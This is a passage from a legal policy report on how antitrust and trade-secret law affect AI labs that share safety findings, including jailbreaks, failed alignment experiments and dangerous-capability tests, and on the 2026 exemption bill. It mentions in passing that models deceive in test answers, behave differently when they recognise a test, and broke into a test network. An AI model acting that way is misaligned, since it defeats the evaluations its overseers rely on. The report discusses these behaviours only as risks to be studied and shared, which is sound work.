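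The Commission objected to only some of the engineers' joint work. It told the companies they could standardise the opening for filling the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid, and jointly develop a software platform for controlling the dose. These projects helped the technology work without limiting how well any company could use it.

AI labs could follow the same approach. A common format for reporting jailbreaks is comparable to a standard filler opening, because each lab can still build the best safeguards it can. An understanding that no lab needs to reduce deception below 2% of test answers would be comparable to the agreement on tank sizes, because a lab that could reach 0.5% would have less reason to try.

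### The European rules

*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) describes Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union as the counterpart of Section 1. It can apply to foreign companies with customers in the EU, and the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Article 101(1) expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development", which was the basis for the case against the German carmakers.

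Article 101 also covers concerted practices, in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation but do not reach a full agreement. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough, and that if a company stays active in the market, courts may presume it used what it learned unless it proves otherwise. So a lab could be held liable just for receiving a rival's launch plans. Its staff would be wise to object, leave the discussion and record that they did.

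European law distinguishes between exchanges that restrict competition "by object" and those that restrict it "by effect". The first kind is so likely to cause harm that the Commission does not have to prove any effects. Its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include in this category exchanges about future prices, commercial strategy and future product features that matter to consumers. For other exchanges, the Commission examines the likely effects, using factors much like those US courts use.

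Companies whose exchange restricts competition can still try to justify it under Article 101(3). They have to meet all four of its conditions by proving that the exchange improves products or promotes technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restrictions are indispensable, and that enough competition remains. This gives labs a clearer way than they have in the United States to argue that technical progress justifies an exchange.

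Antitrust law treats joint research more generously. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a 2023 EU regulation, which states that joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills, assets or activities. The regulation automatically exempts many joint research projects, but competitors generally qualify only if their combined share of the relevant market is 25% or less. Above that share, they must assess the project themselves under the ordinary rules.

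Suppose Labs A and C set up a project to find out why Lab C's method failed. Lab C supplies its experiment records, and Lab A supplies a better way to check how a model behaves outside tests. To qualify for the automatic exemption, the contract would have to give both labs full access to the final results for further research. The contract could not stop either lab from doing independent research in unrelated fields, or in the same field once the project ended. If the labs together had more than 25% of the market, the project could still be lawful, but their lawyers would have more to prove.

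For sharing research priors, a joint project has an advantage over a series of informal exchanges. The labs can justify sharing details of how they ran their experiments because the project needs them. The project's scope also limits what they share, since a project on deception does not require either lab to disclose its launch dates or its plans for unrelated research.

### Telling rivals about a danger and agreeing to slow down

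Suppose Lab B tells its rivals how often its new model broke into the test network. If each rival decides for itself whether to delay its model, the labs have exchanged information but have not agreed to restrict output. If they had promised beforehand to stop work for three months whenever a model broke in that often, the same message would trigger a joint halt in product development.

Felstead analyses one such scheme, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. They would all resume once they had met agreed safety conditions. The scheme would raise little antitrust concern if every pause were voluntary, but a formal commitment might be illegal per se because it would restrict output. In an intermediate version, each developer would sign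 a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one developer's failed test would still reduce another's output.

To trust each other to pause, labs would want written commitments, a duty to notify, outside verification and penalties for cheating, all of which would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement. A warning system needs none of these because it works if the recipient understands the danger, whatever the recipient then does.

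Real cases may be less clear. Three labs might discuss Lab B's result in the morning and each announce a delay that afternoon. The labs could say they responded separately to the same danger, while a plaintiff could say they reached an understanding in the meeting. Each lab could defend itself more easily if the people who received the warning did not discuss release dates with rivals, and if its managers recorded why they chose to delay.

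*Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in federal court in California on 18 September 2026, may test when discussion between rivals becomes an agreement. Four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this made the subscriptions less valuable.

According to Claims Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on 12 September. That day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs object to what they call the "shortcut" of collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down by itself for safety reasons or to companies asking Congress for an exemption.

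The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, without internal documents or confidential witnesses. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It also cites Amodei's remark that labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Two days after the essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs present this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

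The plaintiffs have more support for their claim than those in *Twombly* had, because the companies' leaders openly supported the same proposal. But the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies committed to carrying out the proposal, not just that they supported it. The companies could also argue that some of their statements were requests for government action, which antitrust law generally protects, though it would not protect a private deal to delay products.

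The day after Altman's statement, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. This may be the most significant fact for information sharing. If the suit goes ahead, the plaintiffs will want to know what the labs told one another in that time, because sharing a method for testing models would look very different from discussing when to release them.

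The plaintiffs seek triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. As of 3 October, no court had certified the class, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), and no later ruling has come to light. Even a decision for the plaintiffs might not affect ordinary safety warnings, since their case is about an alleged agreement to slow down.

Project Glasswing raises a different question, about who gets access. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Claude Mythos Preview model generally, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. A company can usually choose its own customers, so this decision would probably not violate Section 1 if Anthropic made it alone.

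An organisation outside the group might still object, such as a security company that could lose business to a competitor with access. Its case would be stronger if members had helped decide whom to exclude, because it could then accuse them of a group boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule automatically to a buying cooperative that had expelled a member, but indicated that the rule might apply if the group had market power or controlled something rivals needed to compete. Early access to an unusually capable model might meet the second condition.

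The case for limited access is also strong. A general release would have helped attackers as well as defenders, and the restriction gave defenders time to repair their software. Anthropic could reduce the antitrust risk by choosing members by published criteria, keeping them out of decisions about their rivals, and widening access once the danger had fallen. Competing members should limit their discussions to the flaws they find and how to fix them.

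### The five sample items

The risks in this table apply to private exchanges among a few leading labs. They are estimates based on the cases above, and a regulator or court might disagree.

| Item | Antitrust risk | A safer way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Low | Send the prompt and let each lab choose its own fix |
| Failed alignment experiment | Low to moderate | Describe the method and all the results, but not what the lab will try next |
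| Dangerous-capability test result | Moderate | Leave out the release date and have an intermediary circulate the warning |
| Training recipe with its tools | Moderate to high | License it, or share the necessary parts in a joint project |
| Ranking of research agendas | High | Publish the experiments behind it |

Sharing Lab A's jailbreak carries little antitrust risk because the jailbreak reveals almost nothing about the lab's prices, costs or plans. Rivals can use it to improve their products immediately. The labs would create an antitrust problem only if they went further, for example by agreeing that none of them would offer chemistry help until they had all fixed the flaw.

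Lab C's failed experiment is a little more sensitive because it shows what the lab has been researching. But the project is over, and the result could save Lab A three months. The risk would rise if Lab C also explained where it had moved the team, or if the labs agreed that nobody should try the method again. Lab C can describe the experiment in full without either, so antitrust law leaves room to share one of the most useful kinds of finding for helping researchers judge what is likely to work.

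Lab B's test result is more strategic because it is current and concerns an unreleased model. A rival that learns how much better the model is could change its own prices or launch plans. Waiting until the release would reduce the antitrust risk but make the warning less useful. An intermediary could instead warn the other labs that a model of a certain size had broken into a well-defended network, without naming Lab B. But so few labs can train such a model that the others might guess whose it was.

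The training recipe is harder to classify. Lab B could lawfully license it to one rival, and that rival might then compete more strongly. A standing agreement among all the leading labs to share their recipes would be riskier because, like the American carmakers' patent agreement, it could leave each lab with less reason to invent something better. The recipe could also reveal Lab B's costs and the design of its next product.

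The ranking of agendas carries the most risk because it shows where Lab C is likely to spend its money. If Labs A and C exchanged rankings regularly, each could predict which problems the other would neglect. They might then divide the work, with Lab A pursuing debate and Lab C studying models' internal states. This could be an efficient way to continue research on a doubtful idea. Outside a properly defined joint project, however, it could look like rivals dividing a market.

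The risk would be lower if the ranking covered only research with no commercial use, or if Lab C published it for everyone. Publishing would not fully protect Lab C, since the plaintiffs in *Buist* built their case on public statements. But Lab C could publish the debate experiments and explain why they failed without announcing what it would fund next. Lab A's assistant would then have evidence to reconsider its view of debate, and Lab A would still have to decide alone whether to pursue debate.

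## Guidance, exemptions and the dispute over whether they are needed

Without a clear court ruling to guide them, a lab's lawyers may advise against exchanges of safety findings that antitrust law would allow. Some people want the antitrust agencies to explain what the law allows, and others want Congress to pass an exemption. Either remedy would help only to the extent that legal doubt stops labs from sharing.

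### Whether legal doubt deters sharing

In a 2024 analysis quoted by Just Security, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, predicted that labs' "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would block most contact between ordinary employees of rival labs unless they had guidance or a safe harbour. A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions. According to Just Security, employees of some leading developers often give the same explanation in off-the-record meetings.

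The delay may matter as much as the risk. A researcher at Lab C could explain the failed alignment experiment to a counterpart at Lab A in a one-hour call. But antitrust advice depends on the details of each case, so a lawyer might need weeks to approve the call. The researcher gains little from it and has other work to do, so the call probably never happens. Getting approval would be even harder for start-ups, which have fewer lawyers.

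Labs have also asked for government help. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) quotes Anthropic's comment that clearer rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), quotes the company's request for guidance from regulators. Yildirim's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, in his September 2026 essay, wanted the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation through a standards body or antitrust waivers.

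This evidence is weaker than it looks because nobody can check off-the-record remarks, and companies that ask for legal protection would benefit from getting it. The firmest evidence is Chris Meserole's testimony that the Frontier Model Forum's members had avoided a particular conversation about countering distillation because of antitrust law. OpenAI and Anthropic used publicly released models in their 2025 joint safety evaluation, and Felstead suggests they may have feared that work on unreleased ones would attract regulators. But a lab also has an obvious commercial reason not to show a rival its next model.

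OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed the company's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 15 September 2026 and said it saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate with them on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He said there was ample precedent and gave the example of airlines, which cooperate on safety while competing for passengers.

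Lehane had little choice but to say that the talks needed no waiver, because saying otherwise would have come close to conceding that they were illegal. Anthropic and Google did not immediately comment, and the published accounts don't describe what the labs discussed. Lehane and Amodei may not disagree, since Amodei was asking that labs be allowed to slow down together, while Lehane was talking about safety work in general.

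The labs' actions are better evidence than Lehane's remarks. The Forum's members have shared information without an exemption since 2025, and Bloomberg reports that this has included information on distillation. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argued that labs have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Legal doubt has evidently not stopped all sharing, though it may have slowed or narrowed it.

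The rival explanation is that labs stay silent for commercial reasons. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because a manager who wants to protect a lead can cite legal advice. Even Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who supports an exemption, said that if companies could coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent".

A lab that posts a failed experiment on its website is acting alone, so it takes much less legal risk than one that sends it privately to a rival. If fear of antitrust law were the main obstacle, labs would publish many more of the failures that are safe to make public. They rarely do, which suggests that effort, embarrassment and commercial secrecy explain most of the silence about failed experiments. Legal doubt about private exchanges matters a good deal, however, for jailbreaks and tests of dangerous capabilities,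 because publishing them could help attackers and a private exchange may be the only responsible way to share them.

### What the existing routes offer

Until December 2024, labs could consult the Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had issued in 2000. The guidelines explained how the agencies would analyse joint projects and set out "safety zones" for those unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew them, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and had fallen behind the case law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

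Labs may have lost less than this suggests. The main safety zone covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market, so it would probably have excluded an exchange among all the leading labs. Another zone covered research projects if there were at least three comparable independent efforts outside them. A joint study of deception by two labs might have qualified, but one by six labs would not have.

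The agencies have asked for public comments on a replacement. Several respondents, including the research organisation RAND and the Mercatus Center's Alden Abbott, urged them to address AI. In April 2026 the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. The agencies had issued no guidance on sharing information about AI risks when Just Security published its article that summer, and none appears to have followed.

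A lab with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion. Either would suit a standing arrangement, such as an intermediary that collects the labs' test results and circulates warnings. But the process often takes months, which is too slow for a jailbreak that already works on three companies' models. Felstead suggests that the Justice Department could invite labs to apply. A favourable letter would reassure them about the department's intentions, but customers could still sue.

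The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers more protection against customers' suits. It requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason instead of treating it as automatically illegal. If the partners notify the agencies, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not three times as much. The Act's definition of a joint venture includes experiments, theoretical analysis and the exchange of research information, so Felstead thinks a well-drafted safety project could qualify.

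This may be the best existing way to share Lab C's failed experiment. Labs A and C could set up a project on why models learn to recognise deception tests, notify the agencies, and pool their records. The Act would not help with an informal call between two researchers, which isn't a joint venture in any practical sense. It also excludes agreements to restrict output, so the labs could not use it to delay their models together. Felstead proposes amending it to allow such agreements if they address a specific danger and last for a fixed time.

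Cybersecurity is the closest precedent for going further. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to exchange information about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies responded with a joint statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Twenty months later, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the act, private companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging certain information about cyber threats and defences, or by helping one another, for cybersecurity purposes.

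Yildirim reports that some experts believe the 2014 statement already covers much of what AI labs want to do. Felstead sees some merit in a similar argument about the 2015 law. Just Security reads that law more narrowly, as covering traditional cybersecurity but not the newer risks. Whether a finding is covered probably depends on what it is. A prompt that makes a model write working malware looks like a cyber threat, but Lab C's experiment on deceptive answers does not.

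The 2015 law also has an expiry date. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November for a short period. In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks's office still described sharing cyber threat information as allowed under existing laws in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026). It is unclear whether Congress has extended the law beyond September 2026. A lab's lawyers would be reluctant to rely on a protection that might lapse every few months when setting up a permanent channel.

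### The 2026 bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, and two members of the House sponsored it there. It would exempt some cooperation between AI companies from antitrust law. Senator Adam Schiff's office, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), named the Frontier Model Forum as one of the channels it would cover. The exemption applies to six risks, each of which may arise while a company is still developing or testing a model:

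| Covered risk | Something a lab might share |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | Accounts that seem to belong to one distillation campaign |
| AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | The results of a hacking test |
| AI disrupts critical infrastructure or makes its operators lose control of it | A fault in an agent that manages part of a power grid |
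| AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, test, contain or shut it down | Signs that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the dangers above | Evidence that agents can run training experiments unaided |
| AI is open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries | A weakness in the systems that protect model weights |

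Companies could exchange information about these risks and give one another "assistance", which includes software, hardware, data and staff. The permitted purposes range from identifying and analysing a risk to preventing it. That wording covers a good deal of safety research and is broader than the Forum's categories.

The bill requires a company to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though it allows an insubstantial part of the action to have another purpose. This test is still stricter than the 2015 law's, and it could exclude research that serves both safety and sales. If Labs A and C exchanged a technique that keeps agents under control and also makes them better at office work, a plaintiff could argue that the commercial benefit was a substantial part of the reason for the exchange.

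The company that receives the information must use it for a covered purpose and have reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. This condition is hard to apply to AI research assistants. Lab A could keep Lab C's notes in a folder that only agents working on safety can search, and record each use. But if it trained an assistant on the notes, the knowledge would be available in every project that used the assistant. Lab A would then struggle to show that it had limited the use of the notes, unless it kept a separate assistant for safety work. The bill doesn't address training models on shared material, so a court would have to decide what controls were reasonable.

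If someone sues, the company must prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that it met the conditions of good faith and exclusive purpose. Normally the plaintiff would have to prove an unreasonable restraint, so this defence gives the company a second way to win. But the company may still have to pay for litigation, since a court might need to examine internal messages to decide why the labs shared something. Careful lawyers would therefore want a written reason for each exchange, which would bring back some of the delay the bill is meant to remove.

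The bill's clause on sharing information and assistance does not permit price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. In the text, these prohibitions apply only to that clause, and not to a separate one that would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI. Banks's office presented them as applying to the whole bill.

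Under the Senate bill, companies that plan such a delay must first send the Justice Department's antitrust chief a written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they do not need approval. The bill sets no waiting period and no maximum length for a delay. The department must keep the notice from the public, so customers might not learn that several labs had agreed to hold back their models. Secrecy could be necessary if the notice described an unfixed flaw, but the bill does not require the department to publish the notice once the danger has passed.

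The Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law if the companies failed to prove their defence. The court could also stop the conduct if the Attorney General showed that it would probably increase the covered risks overall. For example, labs might agree to withhold a model that can find software flaws, and the government might show that hospitals and power companies needed it to repair their systems before attackers found the same flaws.

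The bill's exemption would cover state as well as federal antitrust law, because it uses the 2015 Act's definition. But Congress cannot exempt labs from Article 101 in Europe, and the bill would not release a lab from a promise to keep a partner's information confidential.

### What it would protect among the sample items

Lab A's jailbreak would qualify if the chemistry answer could substantially help someone make a weapon. A jailbreak that only produced insults probably would not. The exemption would change little in either case, because sending a rival a jailbreak already carries a low antitrust risk.

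The bill would do more for Lab B's test result. Seven successful break-ins out of ten attempts are evidence about an offensive cyber weapon, and the covered risks include those that arise during testing, so Lab B could share the result before releasing the model. After notifying the Justice Department, it could also agree with its rivals to delay similar models. It should still leave out its prices and launch plans, because including them would make it harder to prove that the exchange was only about security.

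The bill covers Lab C's failed experiment better than the Forum's agreement does. A model that recognises when it is being tested, and deceives people when it is not, reduces their ability to evaluate it, which is the fourth covered risk. To analyse that risk, a rival would need to know how Lab C trained the model and how often it repeated the experiment, so Lab C could defend sharing the full record. The bill would remove much of the legal doubt about sharing one of the findings most useful for correcting another lab's research prior.

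Lab B could share parts of its training recipe if a rival needed them to reproduce a dangerous behaviour, since assistance includes software and data. It would struggle to defend an exchange of the whole recipe, because it also uses that recipe to make its product. Details of how much computing power each stage needs might also count as cost information.

Lab C's ranking of agendas is the hardest to judge. All eight lines of research may aim to keep AI under human control, so a lawyer could argue that the memo relates to the fourth risk and that the bill therefore protects sharing the ranking. But if the labs used their rankings to divide up research, a plaintiff could call that market allocation, which the information clause does not protect. Few lawyers would want to be the first to test the argument for sharing.

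### The attempt to use the defence bill

Congress passes a defence policy bill almost every year, so legislators often attach other measures to it. Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, tried this with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 18 June. It covers much the same risks as the separate bill, which appeared a month later.

Latta's draft listed weapons first and foreign theft fifth, while the July bill moved theft to the top and added distillation by name. The draft also required companies to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and denied them the exemption if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July version gave labs more certainty and the agencies less discretion by dropping the FTC's role and requiring the Justice Department to argue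 its case under the narrower tests above.

In mid-September, Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report, based on an unnamed source, that legislators had included the Schiff and Banks bill in the defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said at the time that passing anything on AI in the near term would be "challenging". No final defence bill containing the exemption was found as of early December 2026, so labs cannot yet rely on it.

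### Whether Congress should pass it

The Just Security article makes the fullest case for the bill, which its authors helped to shape. They developed their own proposal in 2025 through the Law Reform Institute, which then advised the bill's sponsors and endorsed the result. Their main argument is that agency guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. *Buist v. Anthropic* shows that private plaintiffs exist. The authors also consider speed important, because the cybersecurity law came 20 months after the cybersecurity statement, and AI may change a great deal in that time.

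Support extends beyond the industry. The endorsers listed by Schiff's office include safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, and Google is the only frontier lab among them. Banks's office quoted Gail Slater, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division in 2025 and now works on competition policy at American Compass. She acknowledged that information sharing between rivals can harm competition, but said the exemption was "well crafted to minimize this concern".

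Critics think the leading labs want protection from competition. Ferguson said on 15 September that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption set off his "alarm bells" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Rules that are expensive to follow can keep smaller companies out of a market, and an exemption could then let the remaining companies coordinate. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His position is consistent with his vote to keep the 2000 guidelines, because someone can want clear rules for collaboration without wanting to suspend antitrust law.

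Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the labs' request "a cartel by another name" and objected to dominant companies setting safety standards for everyone else. Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has an interest in the outcome too. But he has identified a real gap in the bill, which would not require the leading labs to let Cohere into their discussions. The bill would, however, protect small developers that share information with one another, and its information clause does not protect boycotts.

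*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the call for an exemption as "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. The Trump administration has described the companies' request as digging a moat, a lasting barrier against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. But Attorney General Todd Blanche said in September that he did not want to prejudge the matter. In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said his team discussed the balance between a strong AI industry and unlawful information sharing "every single day", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

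Antitrust specialists outside government are also wary of exemptions. Most of the experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November 2026 panel opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One cited the long American tradition of disfavouring exemptions and preferred direct regulation of AI. Another feared that Congress would write rules that soon became outdated, and noted that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can change a law. A third wanted business review letters but wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better".

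Agencies can easily withdraw guidance, which is also a reason not to rely on it. Labs that had planned their cooperation around the 2000 guidelines would have lost that reassurance when the agencies voted to scrap them. Guidance could come quickly and would be enough if labs mainly fear government enforcement, but only legislation would give them much protection if their main fear is triple damages in private suits.

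Most of the critics, however, were responding to the idea of a slowdown. The Chamber asked its panel whether labs that coordinate or slow the release of new capabilities need special protection. Law360 described a request for a broad exemption to permit a coordinated slowdown, and Ferguson spoke three days after Amodei had called for one. Their objections apply much less to a lab that tells a rival why an experiment failed. The administration does not oppose every kind of cooperation, since it has promised to help companies coordinate against distillation.

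Congress could therefore pass the bill's protection for information and assistance while it continued to debate coordinated delays. The drafters would object that some dangers call for a joint delay, especially if one lab's caution only gives its rivals time to catch up. But the narrower law would protect the exchanges that matter most for research priors and give rivals less opportunity to restrict output. It would also help settle the dispute over motives, because if labs still kept their failed experiments to themselves, antitrust law would no longer be a plausible explanation.

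## Trade secrets and duties of confidence

An antitrust exemption would make it safer for Lab C to tell Lab A about its failed experiment, but Lab C could still refuse. If it did share the results, it would have to rely on trade secret law and contracts with the recipients to keep them secret, because the exemption would not protect their secrecy. Lab C's contracts with customers and partners may also stop it from sharing at all, because some of what a lab knows belongs partly to them.

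### What counts as a trade secret

The US definition of a trade secret, in the U.S. Code (2021), covers nearly every kind of business, scientific and technical information, including methods, designs and computer code. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*, divides the test into three elements. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) uses almost the same three elements. Dubey (2026) explains in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* that the directive gave the member states their first common definition.

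| Element | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Others who could profit from the information don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means | People who normally deal with such information don't generally know it or have ready access to it, either as a whole or in its exact combination |
| Value | It has actual or potential economic value because it is secret | It has commercial value because it is secret |
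| Protection | The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret | The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret |

The European wording explicitly allows a combination to be secret even if its parts are public. Every ingredient of Lab B's training recipe might appear in published papers, but the recipe would still qualify if nobody outside the lab knew how Lab B combined them.

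European law allows a rival to discover a trade secret independently or to learn it by testing a product on public sale, according to a summary by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, and US law is similar. If Lab A runs Lab C's experiment itself and gets the same result, it can use or share that result as it likes. An owner that sues may have to prove that its secret was hard to discover. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that a divided appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had told the jury that the defendant had to prove the secret was easy to discover.

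### Why confidentiality has to come first

A lab may lawfully share its own secret, but the secret may then lose its protection. The Supreme Court stated in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no obligation of confidence loses the property right in it. If a researcher at Lab C described the failed experiment to a friend at Lab A over dinner, Lab A could argue that it was free to use what the friend had heard.

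A company can lose trade secret protection if its staff ignore the confidentiality agreement it signed. In *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), Convolve had shared technical information with two companies under an agreement that required it to confirm in writing, within 20 days, that any oral disclosure was confidential. It failed to do so for some disclosures, and a federal appeals court held that it had lost protection for them. Researchers from two labs who discuss their work on a call could easily make the same mistake.

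A trade secret can remain protected after its owner discloses it to several rivals, if all of them have promised to keep it confidential. Suppose Lab C told the other five members of a six-company group about its experiment on those terms. The result would no longer give Lab C an advantage over those five, but it could still have value in competing with developers outside the group.

Labs often choose not to share even when a contract would protect them, partly because a court can award damages for a leak but cannot make a rival's researchers forget what they have read. Terms are also hard to agree on. As the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962, a buyer can't judge what information is worth until it has seen it, and by then it has the information. This problem is worse for failures than for recipes. Lab B can describe what its recipe achieves without revealing the recipe, but once Lab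 C tells Lab A that "penalising deceptive answers fails in large models", Lab A has most of what it needs.

A new antitrust exemption would loosen the limits on what rivals may exchange, but most of these reasons for withholding information would remain because trade secret law helps owners control what they choose to share. Governments can compel some disclosure in other ways. California requires AI companies to disclose information about their training data, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reported that a trial court had refused to suspend the law while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it.

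### Knowledge of what failed

Negative know-how is knowledge of what someone has tried and found not to work. Giri, Pastor and Freed explain in *Trade Secret Valuation in IP Disputes* that it is valuable because anyone who has it can avoid paying to explore dead ends. Lab C's record would therefore both correct the research prior of a competitor's assistant and save that competitor money.

American law was slow to protect knowledge of what does not work. The 1939 Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of court-made law, excluded it, according to Jones Day's *Severed Knowledge* (2025). An official comment to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every state has since adopted, extends the definition of a trade secret to information with value "from a negative viewpoint".

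Lawyers disagree about how firmly trade secret law protects negative know-how, the knowledge of what doesn't work. Farella Braun + Martel's *Protecting “What Not to Do” as a Negative Trade Secret* describes it as generally protectable in California, but hard for courts to separate from an employee's general skill and experience, which no employer owns. The lawyer Maxwell Pritt considers its protection an open question under both California and federal law. He recalls that the judge in *Waymo v. Uber*, a dispute over self-driving technology, asked whether engineers had to have lobotomies before starting their next job.

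Courts also expect an owner to define its secret precisely, which IPWatchdog (2017) identifies as a particular problem with large amounts of experimental data. Lab C could probably define its failed experiment by naming the method, the model size and the result, but it could hardly define a research lead's general sense, formed over years of watching projects, that debate between models is unlikely to work.

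One criticism of protecting negative know-how, or knowledge of what does not work, concerns what counts as "using" it. Ferzacca (2020), in *Transforming the Pile of Junk*, draws on the legal scholars Charles Graves and Amir Khoury to describe an engineer who joins a competitor after several failed attempts at a manufacturing process. Strictly applied, the law could make her liable for not repeating her old mistakes. An experienced engineer would then be worth little more to the competitor than a new graduate. Ferzacca also argues that protecting failures does not add to the savings on security that are usually cited to justify trade secret law, because companies pay for security before they know whether an experiment will succeed.

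The argument for protecting knowledge of failures is that it would give a rival an unfair head start. If Lab C spent three months and a large computing budget learning that a method fails, it may object to Lab A getting the same knowledge free. Graves's criticism of this protection is persuasive about people who change jobs, since nobody can separate their experience from the failures that produced it. It applies less to documents that one company lends another under a contract, because both sides know what was shared.

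But the absurd case becomes realistic with an AI assistant. If Lab A promises to stop using Lab C's record after a year, its assistant would then have to recommend an experiment that the record shows will fail, or Lab A would have to find a way to remove that information from the assistant.

Morten, a law professor at New York University, objects more broadly that trade secrecy restricts information about a technology's safety and reliability, so nobody can properly judge what it is worth. *Abandoning Trade Secrets* (Hrdy and Lemley, 2021) argues that when a company abandons a secret, employees who know it should be free to disclose or use it. Lab C has abandoned its method, so on this view its researchers might be free to describe it elsewhere. Lab C could reply that it has abandoned only the method, and that knowledge of the method's failure is still valuable while rivals might try it.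 Hrdy and Lemley were proposing what the law should be, so an employee who relied on their argument would be taking a serious risk.

Ferzacca's own proposal would not change the law. Companies in an industry would sign a contract to send their failures to a central body at regular intervals. Its experts would reject worthless submissions, so that no member could get everyone else's failures in exchange for trivial ones. The body would then remove identifying details, put the failures in a standard form, and circulate a report to members. AI labs would need that form to include model size, the number of runs and how the lab measured the result. The more of this detail a report contains, though, the easier it is to guess whose failure it was.

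### What a confidentiality agreement requires

A confidentiality agreement normally states why the recipient is getting the information and forbids any other use. It also limits who may see the information, often to staff who need it for that purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's covered uses are one such restriction on use. If Lab C shared its record with Lab A for research on deception tests, a product team at Lab A that used it to choose a training method would break the agreement, even if nobody outside Lab A saw the record.

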